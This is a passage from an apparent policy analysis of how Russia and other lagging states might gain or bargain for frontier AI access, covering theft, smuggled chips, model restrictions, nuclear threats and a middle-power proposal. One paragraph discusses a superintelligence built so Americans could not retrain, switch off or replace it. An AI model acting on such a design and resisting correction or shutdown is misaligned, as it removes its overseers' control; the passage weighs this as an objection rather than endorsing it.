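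The first four routes also work well together. A Russian company can run a Chinese model on smuggled American chips and improve it with answers from another model. A nuclear threat would endanger most of this, because Russia gets its models and chips from or through China, which is one of the AI leaders and so would be a target of any general campaign against frontier AI.

Access to AI from partners or by theft also makes falling behind less harmful. In the credibility model, with a 10% chance of nuclear escalation, the laggard would attack only if it thought the chance of domination was above about 30%. If access halved the harm domination would do to the laggard, that threshold would rise to about 61%. The halving is an invented figure, and it is more plausible for economic harm than for military danger. A Russian bank can replace an American chatbot with Qwen, but Qwen would not protect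 Russian submarines from a rival that had learned to find them.

### If the leaders stop sharing

Raschka's 93-day gap compares publicly available models, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If a leader's best private model were nine months ahead of anything it sold, Russia would be a year behind it while appearing to be three months behind.

Governments have begun to restrict access too. On 12 June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could not immediately check its users' nationalities, so it had to turn both models off for everyone. By early July the government had lifted the controls on Fable, but only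 some "trusted" American organizations could use Mythos, which is designed for cybersecurity work. Allied governments learned that Washington could cut off their access in an evening, while Russia lost little because it had no official access to either model.

China may restrict access as well. In June and July 2026, its commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times. The limits could cover open-weight models, though perhaps only future ones. Chinese legal experts had suggested in May that developers should keep the most sensitive models private or restrict them to domestic use. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not yet decided. In a conference speech in July, Xi Jinping said that countries must encourage open source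 but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Moonshot still released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The AI Alliance expects China to regulate Russia's access more tightly but not to end it.

If the releases stopped, Russian companies could keep using and adapting the models they had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind every month. That would strengthen Russia's motive for sabotage or threats, especially if China and the United States closed off their models together. It would probably also lead to more theft, since theft would still be much safer than war.

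Keeping models private might have less effect on Russia than an export ban, because Russia might not know what it was missing. A ban would be public and, unlike a training run, would give Russia a specific grievance on a specific date.

### Bargaining as a middle power

The Forethought proposal is for countries that cannot build superintelligence themselves but have something the leaders in AI want, mainly Britain and other European countries, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The United States needs their help to stay ahead of China, so under the proposal they would provide it and insist on access to frontier AI in return, for their armed forces as well as their companies. They could host data centres, buy shares in AI companies and become such large customers that cutting them off would be expensive.

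These countries would also need an alternative if the United States refused, and Forethought thinks the only one is China. They would have to be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which Forethought admits is far outside what their politicians now consider acceptable. Later, they could demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

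If that failed, they would press for a superintelligence that refuses to help the United States crush other countries. Forethought sees a serious objection, which is that the promise would bind the United States only if Americans could not retrain, switch off or replace the AI, so they would have to give up political and military control permanently. Other countries would also find it very hard to check that Americans had done so. A second-strike nuclear force is meant to add bargaining power at this stage, when the middle powers' economic importance may be shrinking. Of the middle powers Forethought has in mind, only Britain and France have such a force.

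Russia has the nuclear force but little other leverage. It makes no chips that the United States needs, it has few allies to bring along, and it cannot threaten to side with China because it already has. Its usefulness to China is a better asset. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, reportedly told the European Union that China could not accept a Russian defeat in Ukraine, since the United States could then turn its full attention to China. Hamilton and Stent conclude that China gives Russia enough help to avoid losing but not enough to win decisively. China will probably limit its help with AI in the same way, because it has no reason to create another competitor.

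North Korea can offer China a buffer against American troops and can offer Russia weapons and soldiers. These offers don't entitle it to frontier AI, but it could ask both countries to be less strict about computer exports.

Forethought's strategy might also make nuclear weapons more attractive to countries without them. A small arsenal could cost less than a competitive AI industry, particularly if the country expected to steal good models. A government that cared most about its independence might prefer having an arsenal to relying on an alliance.

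### Threatening in order to get access

A state could also use a threat to demand access to AI instead of a halt to its development. Moscow might insist on permission to buy Nvidia chips or use the best American models. The leader would find this much easier to accept than a halt. In the credibility model, a leader asked to give up 10 of its 40 units of gain should agree once it thought the chance of an attack was above about 31%. If granting access meant giving up only 2 units, that threshold would fall to about 6%.

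A demand for access is also clearer, because a Russian engineer can check within minutes whether a model works, whereas nobody can easily check that a company has stopped training one. If the leader hands over the weights, it cannot take them back, so the laggard does not have to trust the leader's promises about that model. Access to a model that stays on American servers is worth less, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June. Chips would be worth the most to Russia, and the United States could ship them in batches as Russia kept its side of a bargain.

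But asking for less does not make the lagging state more willing to attack. It would still have to prefer a risk of nuclear war to going without access, and an attack on data centres would destroy what it wanted. Asking for access also weakens its claim that a rival's AI threatens its survival, since a government that believed this would be more likely to ask for a halt. The leader might reasonably conclude that the lagging state wanted a better deal and was bluffing about war.

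The threat would be slightly more believable if the laggard were defending access it already had, because it would then be deterring a change instead of compelling one. But Russia's most valuable access is to Chinese models, and it is hard to imagine Russia threatening China with nuclear war because Alibaba had stopped publishing its Qwen models.

The leader would have its own reasons to refuse. A model able to find software flaws could help Russia attack the country that supplied it. Giving in once would also invite the same demand when the next model came out, perhaps from North Korea as well. If each concession reduces the leader's gain of 40 by 2, ten of them would halve it.

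A trade is more likely to work than a threat. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme, and the United States promised it fuel oil and two nuclear power reactors. North Korea received much of the oil, but the deal collapsed in 2002 and 2003, and nobody finished the reactors. In a similar deal today, North Korea might accept limits on its missiles or warheads in exchange for computers and access to AI services. Washington has wanted such limits for decades, and Kim would not have to convince anyone that he would go to war over access to AI.
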